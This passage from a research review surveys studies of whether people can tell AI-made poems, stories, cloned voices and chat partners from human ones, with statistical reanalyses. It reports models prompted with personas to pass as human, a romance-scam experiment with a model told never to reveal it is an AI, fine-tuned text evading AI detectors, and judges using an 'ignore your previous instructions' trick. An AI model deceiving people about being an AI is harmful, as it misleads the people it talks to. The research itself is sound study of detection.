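Holyoak, who is also a poet, ran a much smaller test with a newer model and better readers. In 2025 he wrote an 18-line poem inspired by a dying prince's words in the television series *The Leopard*. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) reports that the poem took him three and a half months. He then gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for a poem of the same length, which it finished in under a minute. Holyoak's poem had never been online, so the model could not have learned from it.

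Two poets compared the poems without knowing which one GPT-5 had written, and both identified it correctly. One was a senior editor and critic, and the other had won an award as a youth poet laureate. The younger poet found GPT-5's poem bland and conventional in form, and the older one described it as a set of platitudes in a single voice. It used rhyming couplets throughout, while Holyoak's poem alternated formal stanzas with short unrhymed fragments.

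Two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time. Two judges who each had only a 22% chance of answering correctly would both be right about once in twenty attempts. The test also used only one pair of poems, one of them by the researcher who organised it. The two experts could explain their correct answers, but the test does not measure how often experts recognise AI poems.

It also differs from Porter and Machery's experiment in the model, the prompt, the judges and the human poem, so the better result cannot be credited to expertise alone. Holyoak notes that experts, like other readers, tend to assume that the poem they prefer is human. This habit helps experts who prefer complexity when the AI poem is simple, but it would mislead them if the AI poem were the more complex one. Holyoak expects that a poet could get better poems from a model by refining the prompts or training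 it further on one writer's collected works.

### Which stories stand for human writing

*Bot or not* (Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, *Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026) compared three short stories by people with three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one story, with a label that was sometimes false. They rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), but they also rated any story higher when they thought a person had written it.

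In two further experiments, 905 people in total each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the one a human wrote. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), a news agency report, includes only the lower figure, that four in ten people could identify the AI stories. The researchers summarize the results as no better than chance.

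If the 905 people were split about equally between the two experiments, the 12-point gap is more than three times what sampling error would usually produce, so it probably came from something else, such as the stories or the instructions. Six stories are too few to represent fiction in general. People who reported more expertise with AI did better, while expertise in fiction made no difference, which fits the evidence that practice with AI text matters more than knowledge of a genre.

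The abstract names the generator only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models since 2022. Tran (2026) notes in *Can You Tell When It’s AI?* that a preprint existed in 2025, so the original stories were at least several months old when newspapers reported the results in August 2026. Weisberg told reporters that public assumptions about AI were "increasingly out of date". That is a fair reading of the ratings, but without knowing the model version or the prompt, nobody can tell how out of date the experiment itself is.

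Other studies have compared models with very different human writers. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave the same 100 writing tasks to ChatGPT and to 100 students, who wrote one story each. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people read two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The students set a lower literary standard than Moravia, but 100 stories give a much better idea of what people write than one does. Marco and colleagues got opposite results with different human writers and readers. In 2024, critics ranked stories by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's, and in 2025, readers rated a small language model above the average human writer.

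Even celebrated authors may be a weak comparison if the task doesn't suit them. Lawrence (2025), a fantasy novelist, recruited Robin Hobb and two other successful fantasy writers, all known for long novels, for a public quiz of eight human and AI stories of about 350 words each. Voters judged three stories correctly and three wrongly and were undecided about two, and they rated the AI stories higher on average, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence thinks that novellas of 20,000 words would have produced "a 100% result in favour of the humans", but he could not have persuaded enough people to read them.

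### One model, before and after further training

The clearest evidence that elicitation matters comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a full account of what should happen in it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material, a far more detailed prompt than Porter and Machery's single line.

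The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples) on the complete works of 30 of the living authors, using a separate copy of the model for each. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. The training data did not include the original passages on which they had based the writing task.

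The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw a human and an AI imitation side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. For the expert readers' judgments of style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Because the two odds are inverses, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. Those odds are therefore about 2.86, which means that experts chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. The table shows all the ratios converted this way.

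| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted models | Chose AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Experts strongly preferred the human passages before the researchers fine-tuned the model, but preferred the AI passages afterwards. The experts' preference for the AI's writing quality is the least certain of the fine-tuning results, with a plausible range of 52% to 63%. General readers preferred the AI passages for quality even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the two groups' preferences were closer but still differed.

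The two columns differ in more than fine-tuning. The first combines three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors. But the AI's share of choices rose for 29 of those 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality, so the change in authors cannot explain most of the shift. Each fine-tuned version of that model wrote only one passage, so the second column is based on just 30 AI passages.

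The human comparison also limits the result. The "expert human writers" in the paper's full title imitated other authors for $75 a passage. The fine-tuned models beat these trained writers at imitating Rushdie, but that doesn't show the models can write better than Rushdie himself.

### From preference to detection

Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask readers which passages came from an AI, so their study does not measure how often people can tell. If readers had called the better-written passage human, a habit Holyoak describes, the experts would have been right about 73% of the time with prompted models and 42% with fine-tuned ones. General readers would have gone from 43% to 30%. These figures show how better AI writing can make a reliable instinct misleading, but they are not predictions, because experienced readers can enjoy a passage and still notice signs of AI.

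The researchers did measure detection by software. Pangram, the commercial detector that did best on Russell's articles, caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, or one of 30. Another detector, GPTZero, caught 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

The loss of familiar clues seems to explain part of the change. Experts disliked the prompted passages that Pangram flagged most confidently, and about 16% of this effect was associated with the density of clichés. After fine-tuning, that share was close to zero. General readers did not object to flagged passages even before fine-tuning.

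Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the models a detailed account of the events in each passage, so the models didn't have to invent a plot. This may have removed some clues to AI fiction. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a University of Maryland and Google DeepMind study of more than 50,000 AI stories, which found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single thread, while human stories are more ambiguous and move around more in time. A detector or reader who relies on plot might therefore do better with whole stories than with the passages Chakrabarty and colleagues used.

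### How a result expires without a new release

Findings about a model's default output can go out of date without a new release, because someone may find a better way to use the existing model. GPT-4o was already on sale when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned it. The median cost of training it on one author's work and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with about $25,000 to pay one of the human writers for the same length. A study of only the prompted version could have correctly reported that experts preferred human prose, and a customer with the author's books could then have reversed that result by fine-tuning the same model.

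Fine-tuning technically creates a new model, since it changes the numbers inside the old one. But counting each fine-tuned version as a new model would make the problem worse for anyone who wants to quote a study, because thousands of customers can create such versions privately, without a release date or version name that a later researcher could look up.

Smaller changes also matter. In an account of research at Temple University (2025), the researcher Chein says that AI gets "a lot better" at producing text that feels human when people refine or select its outputs. Chein's team used first answers instead, so its results, like those for unselected images, reflect casual use rather than the most convincing text someone could produce with care.

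The human advantage in longer work may likewise depend on how the model is used. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers is fairly confident that the imitation of style will carry over to longer work, but considers it harder to keep plot, pacing and character consistent across a whole book. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a person can already work around this by guiding a model through a book one short passage at a time, and note that some companies sell tools for this. Lawrence's novellas would then test the person guiding the model as well as the model itself.

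## Cloned voices: different questions, different answers

A voice clone imitates a person's speech in roughly the way Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models imitated an author's prose, but it needs far less material. Current tools can build a clone that reads out any text from a few minutes of recordings, or even a few seconds. In experiments on artificial voices, listeners have scored from 38% to 86% correct, partly because researchers ask them different questions. Some ask whether a recording is artificial, while others ask whether two recordings come from the same person, or how real a voice sounds. The same clone can pass easily on one question and fail on another.

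### One speaker per language

The experiment in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) is now mainly of historical interest. Its fakes came from VITS, a text-to-speech program trained on a large set of recordings of one woman speaking English and another speaking Mandarin. The clips lasted 2 to 11 seconds. Of the 529 listeners, 260 judged 20 clips one at a time. The other 269 heard real and fake versions of the same sentence in pairs and picked the fake.

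Listeners who heard single clips caught 73% of the fakes and recognised 68% of the real recordings, an accuracy of 70% and a d′ of about 1.07. Listeners who heard pairs were right 86% of the time, although that d′ predicts only 78%. They probably did better than predicted because both clips in a pair contained the same sentence, which let them compare the two versions word by word. Someone who receives a suspicious phone call has no genuine version to compare, and Mai and colleagues call the pair test unrealistic. They also acknowledge that VITS was already behind the best speech generators of 2023.

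### The same clones, two questions

Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a much stronger tool in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in January 2024. They gave the service only the first two recordings each speaker had made.

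In one experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one speaker, for 83% of the pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of the same voice (rounded to about 80% in the paper's summary), and for 11% of the pairs with two similar-sounding people.

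In the other experiment, 300 different people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated, after hearing two examples of each. The clips in the study averaged about five seconds. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, for an accuracy of 64% and a d′ of about 0.73.

People took the clones for the right person about 80% of the time but for real recordings only 39% of the time. Both results can hold because a clone can keep the speaker's pitch and accent while still sounding slightly synthetic. Quoting the 80% as the share of AI voices that people mistake for real ones roughly doubles the figure Barrington and colleagues found when they asked that question directly.

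Tang and Groh (November 2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same-person question in *VIPBench*. They used Cartesia's Sonic 3, a newer commercial tool, to clone 100 American public figures, each from a single recording averaging about 12 seconds. Listeners answered "same" for only 59% of the clones, compared with 69% of pairs of real recordings of one speaker and 26% of pairs of different speakers. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas Barrington's speakers had all recorded themselves with the same web application, which made two recordings of one person easier to match. The low figure for clones therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cloning has got worse.

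A fairer comparison places each clone's score on a scale where 0% is the score of a different speaker and 100% is the score of the real one. Tang and Groh's clones scored 77% on this scale, and Barrington's scored 81%. The raw figures differ by 24 points, but these percentages show no clear change. They are rough, because one paper reports averages and the other medians.

### A voice that belongs to nobody

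Companies also sell generic synthetic voices, which a model generates to fit a description such as "young, female, British". These voices don't copy a particular person's voice, so there is no original to compare them with.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested generic and cloned voices with ElevenLabs in October 2024. They made 40 generic voices by choosing a sex, an age group and an accent, and cloned 40 real speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Every voice read one sentence in English. One group of 50 people in Britain judged the generic voices mixed with recordings of the 40 real speakers, and another 50 judged the clones mixed with the same recordings.

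| | Group that heard generic voices | Group that heard clones |
|---|---|---|
| AI voices judged human | 41% | 58% |
| Real voices judged human | 81% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 52% |
| d′ | 1.30 | 0.10 |

People could usually tell the generic voices from real ones, but they were almost guessing with the clones, although both came from one company in the same month. A third group of 50 heard all three kinds together and called 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. (The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in this group, but its own percentages imply about 0.9.)

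Listeners judged the same real recordings to be human 81%, 72% or 62% of the time, depending on which fakes accompanied them. Lavan and colleagues suggest that real voices seem more human beside obvious fakes, and that people doubt their own judgment when the fakes are good. The false alarm rate from one voice study therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even if both use the same real recordings.

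Results for generic voices don't carry over to clones, and results for clones of strangers may not carry over to clones of people the listener knows. Lavan's listeners had never met the speakers, so they could only compare each voice with their general idea of a human voice. A parent who hears a clone of their child can compare it with years of memories, and may notice that it sounds human but not like their child. Barrington's same-person question is closer to that situation, but her listeners compared the clone with a clip they had heard seconds earlier. Even in Tang and Groh's study of public figures, listeners failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four in 78% of trials.

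Questions about preference and trust get different answers again. Lavan's listeners rated the generic voices as less real than the human ones (45 against 64 out of 100) but slightly more trustworthy (58 against 54). In August 2026, the research company Askable published a comparison of nine text-to-speech models with human recordings of the same conversations, using nearly 4,500 blind pairs. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* that listeners cared more about whether the emotion fitted than about whether the voice sounded human. An AI voice can win such a comparison even if every listener knows it is artificial.

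### Length, script and language

Barrington's listeners scored 64% on ElevenLabs clones and Lavan's scored 52%. Lavan and colleagues gave the service more speech to learn from, which may have improved the clones. They also removed background noise, breaths and hesitations from every clip, real or artificial, reasoning that a fraudster would remove obvious faults too. Such sounds seem to matter, because everyone in Barrington's real-or-AI experiment correctly classified the same six recordings, all real, and these contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

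Whether the speech is scripted matters as well. Barrington and colleagues played 25 new clips to 30 more people. The listeners' median accuracy was 57% on sentences that speakers had read aloud and 77% on spontaneous answers. The 52% for Lavan's voices, which only read sentences aloud, is close to the lower figure. But the spontaneous clips tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the two effects. In the main experiment, longer clips and unscripted clips were both easier to judge. Mai and colleagues found almost no effect of length on single clips, but their clips were all short and scripted. The fake Biden call lasted 40 seconds, far longer than the typical clip in any of these experiments.

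Barrington and colleagues suggest that people ask open-ended questions if they suspect a caller is fake. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The clones in their study read transcripts of a real person's spontaneous answers. The transcription software may have dropped the "ums" that made the real speaker sound human, but a scammer with a current voice agent would not depend on a transcript.

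Evidence on language is mixed, partly because it covers two separate questions, whether the language spoken matters and whether it matters that the listener understands it. Mai's English and Mandarin listeners, each judging their own language, did about equally well. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, who were right 59% of the time overall and did better in their own language. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (MPIEA, 2026) reports that people who knew no German rated synthetic German voices as more human than native speakers did, but could still generally tell the synthetic voices from real ones.

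A Korean experiment produced one of the highest recent scores. Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026) had 36 native Korean listeners identify the type of voice they heard, and the listeners were right in 75.4% of trials, according to Ramos. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 for listeners without response bias. The score may be high because the tool was worse at Korean than other tools are at English, or because it was a weaker tool overall.

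### Are voices easier to judge than pictures or text?

Ramos's review concludes that people are better at telling AI from human content when it is a voice than when it is an image, and better with images than with text. The conclusion about voices is based on three studies, and the table splits one of them into its two kinds of voice.

| | Tool | Source speech | Clips | Listeners | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
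| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | Two recordings per speaker | About 5 seconds on average, English | 300 | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | ElevenLabs clones | About 4 minutes per speaker | One sentence, English | 50 | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | ElevenLabs | None | One sentence, English | 50 | 70% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Not given by Ramos | Not given | Length not given, Korean | 36 | 75% |

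Ramos counts Lavan's study among those in which people clearly beat chance. That is true only of the generic voices, and a table in Ramos's review quotes the study's warning that listeners sometimes cannot tell the difference. Without the generic voices, the evidence that people can detect AI voices is Barrington's 64% and results from 36 people in Korea. The 64% is no better than the score Högemann and colleagues' judges got on pictures of landscapes and buildings.

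Hearing could still give people some advantage. Speech unfolds over time, so a listener has more chances to notice a flaw, such as a badly timed pause, than someone looking at a photograph. Cooke and colleagues' participants did slightly better on sound than on images. But listeners' brains may also register differences that they can't use. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners any better at identifying those voices.

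The age of the voice tools explains more of the difference between studies. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with 138 voice systems instead of 13. Its 1,768 players heard one clip at a time and learned after each whether it was real or fake. They caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older family of text-to-speech models, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. A study that uses older, freely downloadable models can therefore overstate how well people would detect the voices a scammer would buy.

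The overall result seems more stable, but it still suggests that the newer fakes were harder to tell from real recordings. Players caught 72.9% of the fakes in the 2021 game and 71.2% in the new one, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the faults in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of real recordings. Under signal detection theory, however, greater suspicion alone would also have raised the hit rate, to about 80%. Because the hit rate stayed near 71%, players' ability to tell fake from real (d′) must have fallen, from about 1.2 to 0.9. They also became readier to answer "fake".

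That readiness does not necessarily reflect a loss of trust in society. Some of the real speech in the new game came from collections published after 2021, and may have sounded odder than the original recordings. Lavan's experiments also show that people doubt the same real voices more within a single session when the fakes around them are good, without a change in general attitudes.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the remaining variation. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 recordings of scam calls, some by human speakers and some by AI, and got only 37.5% right. If the two kinds were equally common, listeners did worse than they would have by guessing. The experiment was tiny, and individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16. But its listeners faced a difficulty that people judging neutral sentences do not, because a human scammer reading from a script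 can sound artificial.

### Talking to the voice

In all these experiments, people listened to recordings, but a phone scammer may also have to respond to what the victim says. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by testing nine systems that take in speech and answer aloud, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, usually 20 to 60 seconds long. Another 397 people listened and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

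Raters judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. For real conversations between two people, the figure was 87% in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems fell short mostly in rhythm, stress and emotion, and they seldom hesitated or said "um". Raters scored their logic and memory close to human level. The judgments date from September 2025 or earlier, so they describe systems that were more than a year old by late 2026.

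Some of the preparation made the AI voices harder to detect. Li and colleagues discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions because the systems could not imitate interrupting. A person on a live call would notice a slow reply or a voice that never interrupts, and could ask an awkward question. But that person would also be busy talking and might not suspect anything.

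Researchers can now run live calls on a large scale, but the available examples don't measure whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, December 2026) describes a study in which 4,300 US adults debated politics by phone with AI callers. Whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference to persuasion. The testing company Artificial Analysis has people carry out the same task in separate live calls with two unnamed voice models, then asks which conversation they preferred (*Speech Agent Arena Overview*). A model could therefore rank first even if every caller could tell it was AI.

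## Conversation: repeated Turing tests

People can question a chat partner they suspect is an AI, but they can only reread an article or replay a recording. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed a test based on such questioning in 1950. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run versions of it on several generations of language models. Few other teams have repeated a similar test as AI generators changed, so Jones and Bergen's series makes it easier to separate the effect of a new model from that of a new experiment.

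### Two versions of the test

Turing first described a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who pretends to be her. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. In the version researchers now treat as standard, called a three-party test, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time. Both of these hidden partners, called witnesses, try to seem human, and the judge says which is the person. In the simpler two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine.

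A two-party test is like the single-item format and usually gives a pass rate, the share of chats in which judges call the machine human. A three-party test is like the pair format and gives a win rate, the share of rounds in which judges pick the machine as the human. As in those formats, response bias affects the pass rate but not the win rate.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Some writers therefore treat a 30% pass rate as his standard, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing.

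### GPT-4 and a single witness

For the two-party test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. About 100 served as human witnesses. Each of the others questioned one witness for five minutes. The witness was a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that follows simple rules.

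Jones and Bergen prompted both OpenAI models to play a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, misspelled words and did not take the game very seriously. They adapted the prompt from the most successful of many they had tried with GPT-4 in an earlier exploratory study, where it had a pass rate of 49.7% over 855 games. They also delayed each reply according to its length, so that speed would not reveal which replies came from a model.

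| Witness | Judged human | d′ (against real people) |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 67% | |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 |

Jones and Bergen had decided in advance that a model would pass if its pass rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was, and GPT-4 met that standard. The claim in their title, that people cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human, is stronger. If it were true, judges would have called both human equally often, but they called people human significantly more often, 67% of the time against 54% for GPT-4. If half the conversations had been with people and half with GPT-4, judges would have been right about 57% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing.

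The 67% pass rate for real people can change even if nobody releases a new model. Jones and Bergen think it reflects what people expect of AI. When chatbots are bad, a person is easy to recognise, but as judges come to expect more of chatbots, they mistake more people for machines.

Judges had scored better a year earlier in a far larger two-party game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where, in its first month, more than 1.5 million people had over 10 million two-minute conversations, either with each other or with one of several language models. Players were right 60% of the time when the partner was a bot and 73% of the time when it was a person, a d′ of about 0.87. Wellyanto and colleagues quote an overall accuracy of 68%, which is higher than the average of those two figures, so players must have met people more often than bots.

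Players in that game had less time than Jones and Bergen's judges but were better at telling people from machines. The most likely reason is that their score averages over several models, some easier to spot than GPT-4. The players also differed from the judges in that they had chosen to play and averaged several chats each. Some pretended to be bots for fun, which would have lowered the score.

### The persona prompt

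*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the three-party experiments. Jones and Bergen had run the first two by April 2025, one with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego (average age 21) and one with 158 Prolific workers (average age 39). Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as judge and four as human witness, and never learned whether their verdicts were right. The two experiments produced 1,023 games.

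The models were GPT-4.5, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and, as a weaker comparison, GPT-4o. The no-persona prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, which is a form of curation.

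The table gives the win rates, along with those from a later fifteen-minute experiment.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
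| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of rounds, the figure that people quote. Without the persona, the same model won 36%, not significantly more often than ELIZA. A few sentences about slang and shyness therefore raised its win rate by 37 points. GPT-4o's results also depended on the set-up. It won only 21% of its three-party rounds without a persona, but Jones and Bergen report that with one it had a pass rate of 77% in a two-party test.

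The students did better than the online workers against each of the six machine witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that it helped the students to have more in common with their human witnesses, who attended the same university and could answer questions about campus lunch spots. The online workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects, and the students asked more logic and mathematics questions, but this explains little of the gap, because the students did better with all but one of the strategies.

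Whether a model passes also depends on which group takes part. Without a persona, both models won significantly fewer than half of their rounds against students but not against online workers, so a study of online workers alone could have reported that both models passed with hardly any prompting. The evidence for that conclusion would have been weak, since GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 rounds with online workers, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 31% to 53%.

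### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The rise from 54% to 73% may not be due only to the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, because the test also changed. Judges now had a real person to compare with the machine, and the persona was different. Each judge played four rounds instead of one and also took turns as a witness, so they knew what it was like to try to seem human. Half of the project used students. The time limit, the plain messaging window and ELIZA stayed the same.

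ELIZA did not change between the two tests, so it offers a rough check on the change of format. From its d′ of 1.21 in the two-party test, the formula for pairs predicts a three-party win rate of about 20%, and its actual rate was 23%. The same formula predicts about 40% for GPT-4. On the three-party scale, the rise was therefore from about 40% to 73%, larger than the published percentages suggest. But that rise reflects a new persona and new judges as well as a new model, and the persona had a 37-point effect, so the prompt could account for much of the rise.

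Advice about what to ask also went out of date. In 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, one of the best results for any strategy. In the 2025 experiments, these questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen note that language models train on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can imitate it easily.

### Longer chats

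Judges in the first three-party experiments had only five minutes to identify the machine and exchanged a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen addressed the objection that this was too short with a third experiment, in which 205 Prolific workers played rounds of exactly fifteen minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Judges still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama 3.1 with the persona, and Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause the original result.

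The extra time probably helped judges a little. Llama's win rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56% with the same prompt, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is big enough to rule out chance, but they are about the same size. They also make it hard to tell whether GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.5 at passing for human. GPT-5 won 59% of its rounds, 16 points fewer than GPT-4.5 had won with online workers. But Llama lost nine points without any change of model, and the remaining seven points are well within random error.

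Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Nobody outside the company can now repeat the experiment behind the 73%. The published transcripts survive, but unlike old photographs, they are a poor substitute for the original test, because a judge who reads a transcript cannot ask questions. According to Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the people and AI models in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) who judged witnesses without questioning them did worse than chance.

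Reading more of a conversation does not reliably help either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people tried to pick out real group discussions from simulated ones and succeeded 61% of the time. Their success rate rose with discussion length up to eight messages and then seemed to fall, though only the result at eight messages was statistically significant.

### Better questions

Most judges in the Jones and Bergen experiments did not question the witnesses very hard. In the five-minute three-party games, 61% involved small talk and only 12% involved questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or used a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried these tactics. Jones and Bergen caution that the tactics may not have caused the accuracy, since skilled judges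 may be more likely to think of them.

They concede that experts in AI or psychology might do better, as might judges with practice and feedback or a financial incentive. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in any of the experiments. Milička and colleagues similarly found that AI use made no difference when people judged Czech texts, but being told the right answer after each attempt did.

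Others have tested some of these conditions. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older models more than 90% of the time. One of these, which used GPT-4-Turbo, had no time limit. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) introduces a version that pays both the judge and the human witness a bonus when the judge is right, which gives the witness a reason to help the judge instead of trying to be funny.

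None of this work covers the current generation of models. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest in Jones and Bergen's series. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* page describes a planned project to test whether more capable models change people's accuracy, their confidence or both.

### Whether a prompted model has really passed

The objection that the result depends on the persona is harder to answer than the one about the time limit. Jones and Bergen argue that every AI system needs instructions, even ELIZA, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. A company could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, much as the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o learned an author's style. But Jones and Bergen accept that even very capable models could not work out on their own how to seem human, and that nobody knows how far the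 result depends on their particular prompt.

Win rates with a persona prompt are relevant to whether someone could use a public model to deceive people, since a deceiver would write such a prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models" to pass. Win rates without a persona are a better guide to whether people would recognise an ordinary chatbot.

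If judges could not tell the two witnesses apart, the machine would win half of the time, so a win rate of 73% also makes it unclear whether "indistinguishable" is the right word. Brunet proposes measuring how far a judge's accuracy lies from 50% in either direction, so that a judge who is reliably wrong counts as telling the two apart. By that measure, GPT-4.5 with the persona is 23 points from chance, and ELIZA is 27 points from chance in the other direction. Llama with the persona came closest to being indistinguishable, with a win rate of 56% overall, but that figure averages 45% for students and 65% for online workers.

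Jones and Bergen reply that people vary too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win most rounds because of their manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. This supports the claim that GPT-4.5 could pass for some person, but it does not show that the model resembles a typical person, because the model beat a broad range of human witnesses. The judges were picking whichever witness better fitted their idea of a human, as people had when judging StyleGAN2 faces. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. They also expect results to change quickly as people's idea of AI changes.

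### Judges who have not been warned

Participants in a Turing test know that an AI may be present, while people on the internet are not usually looking for one. Jones and Bergen therefore called their 2024 result a likely lower bound on how often AI could deceive people outside the test.

A small experiment on romance scams suggests that people notice clues they don't use. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 participants chatted with two partners, a human operator and a language model instructed never to reveal what it was. They trusted the model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. A few had brief doubts, usually because the partner seemed to know so much. Once the researchers told them that one of the two was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. The announcement both warned them and let them choose between the two partners instead of judging each one separately.

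People who work with an AI may not identify it even when asked directly. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked on a task in three-member text chats, some of which included one or two AIs. Afterwards, they labelled each teammate human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 32% of the AI teammates AI, but also 28% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1 if "not sure" counts as not labelling the teammate AI.

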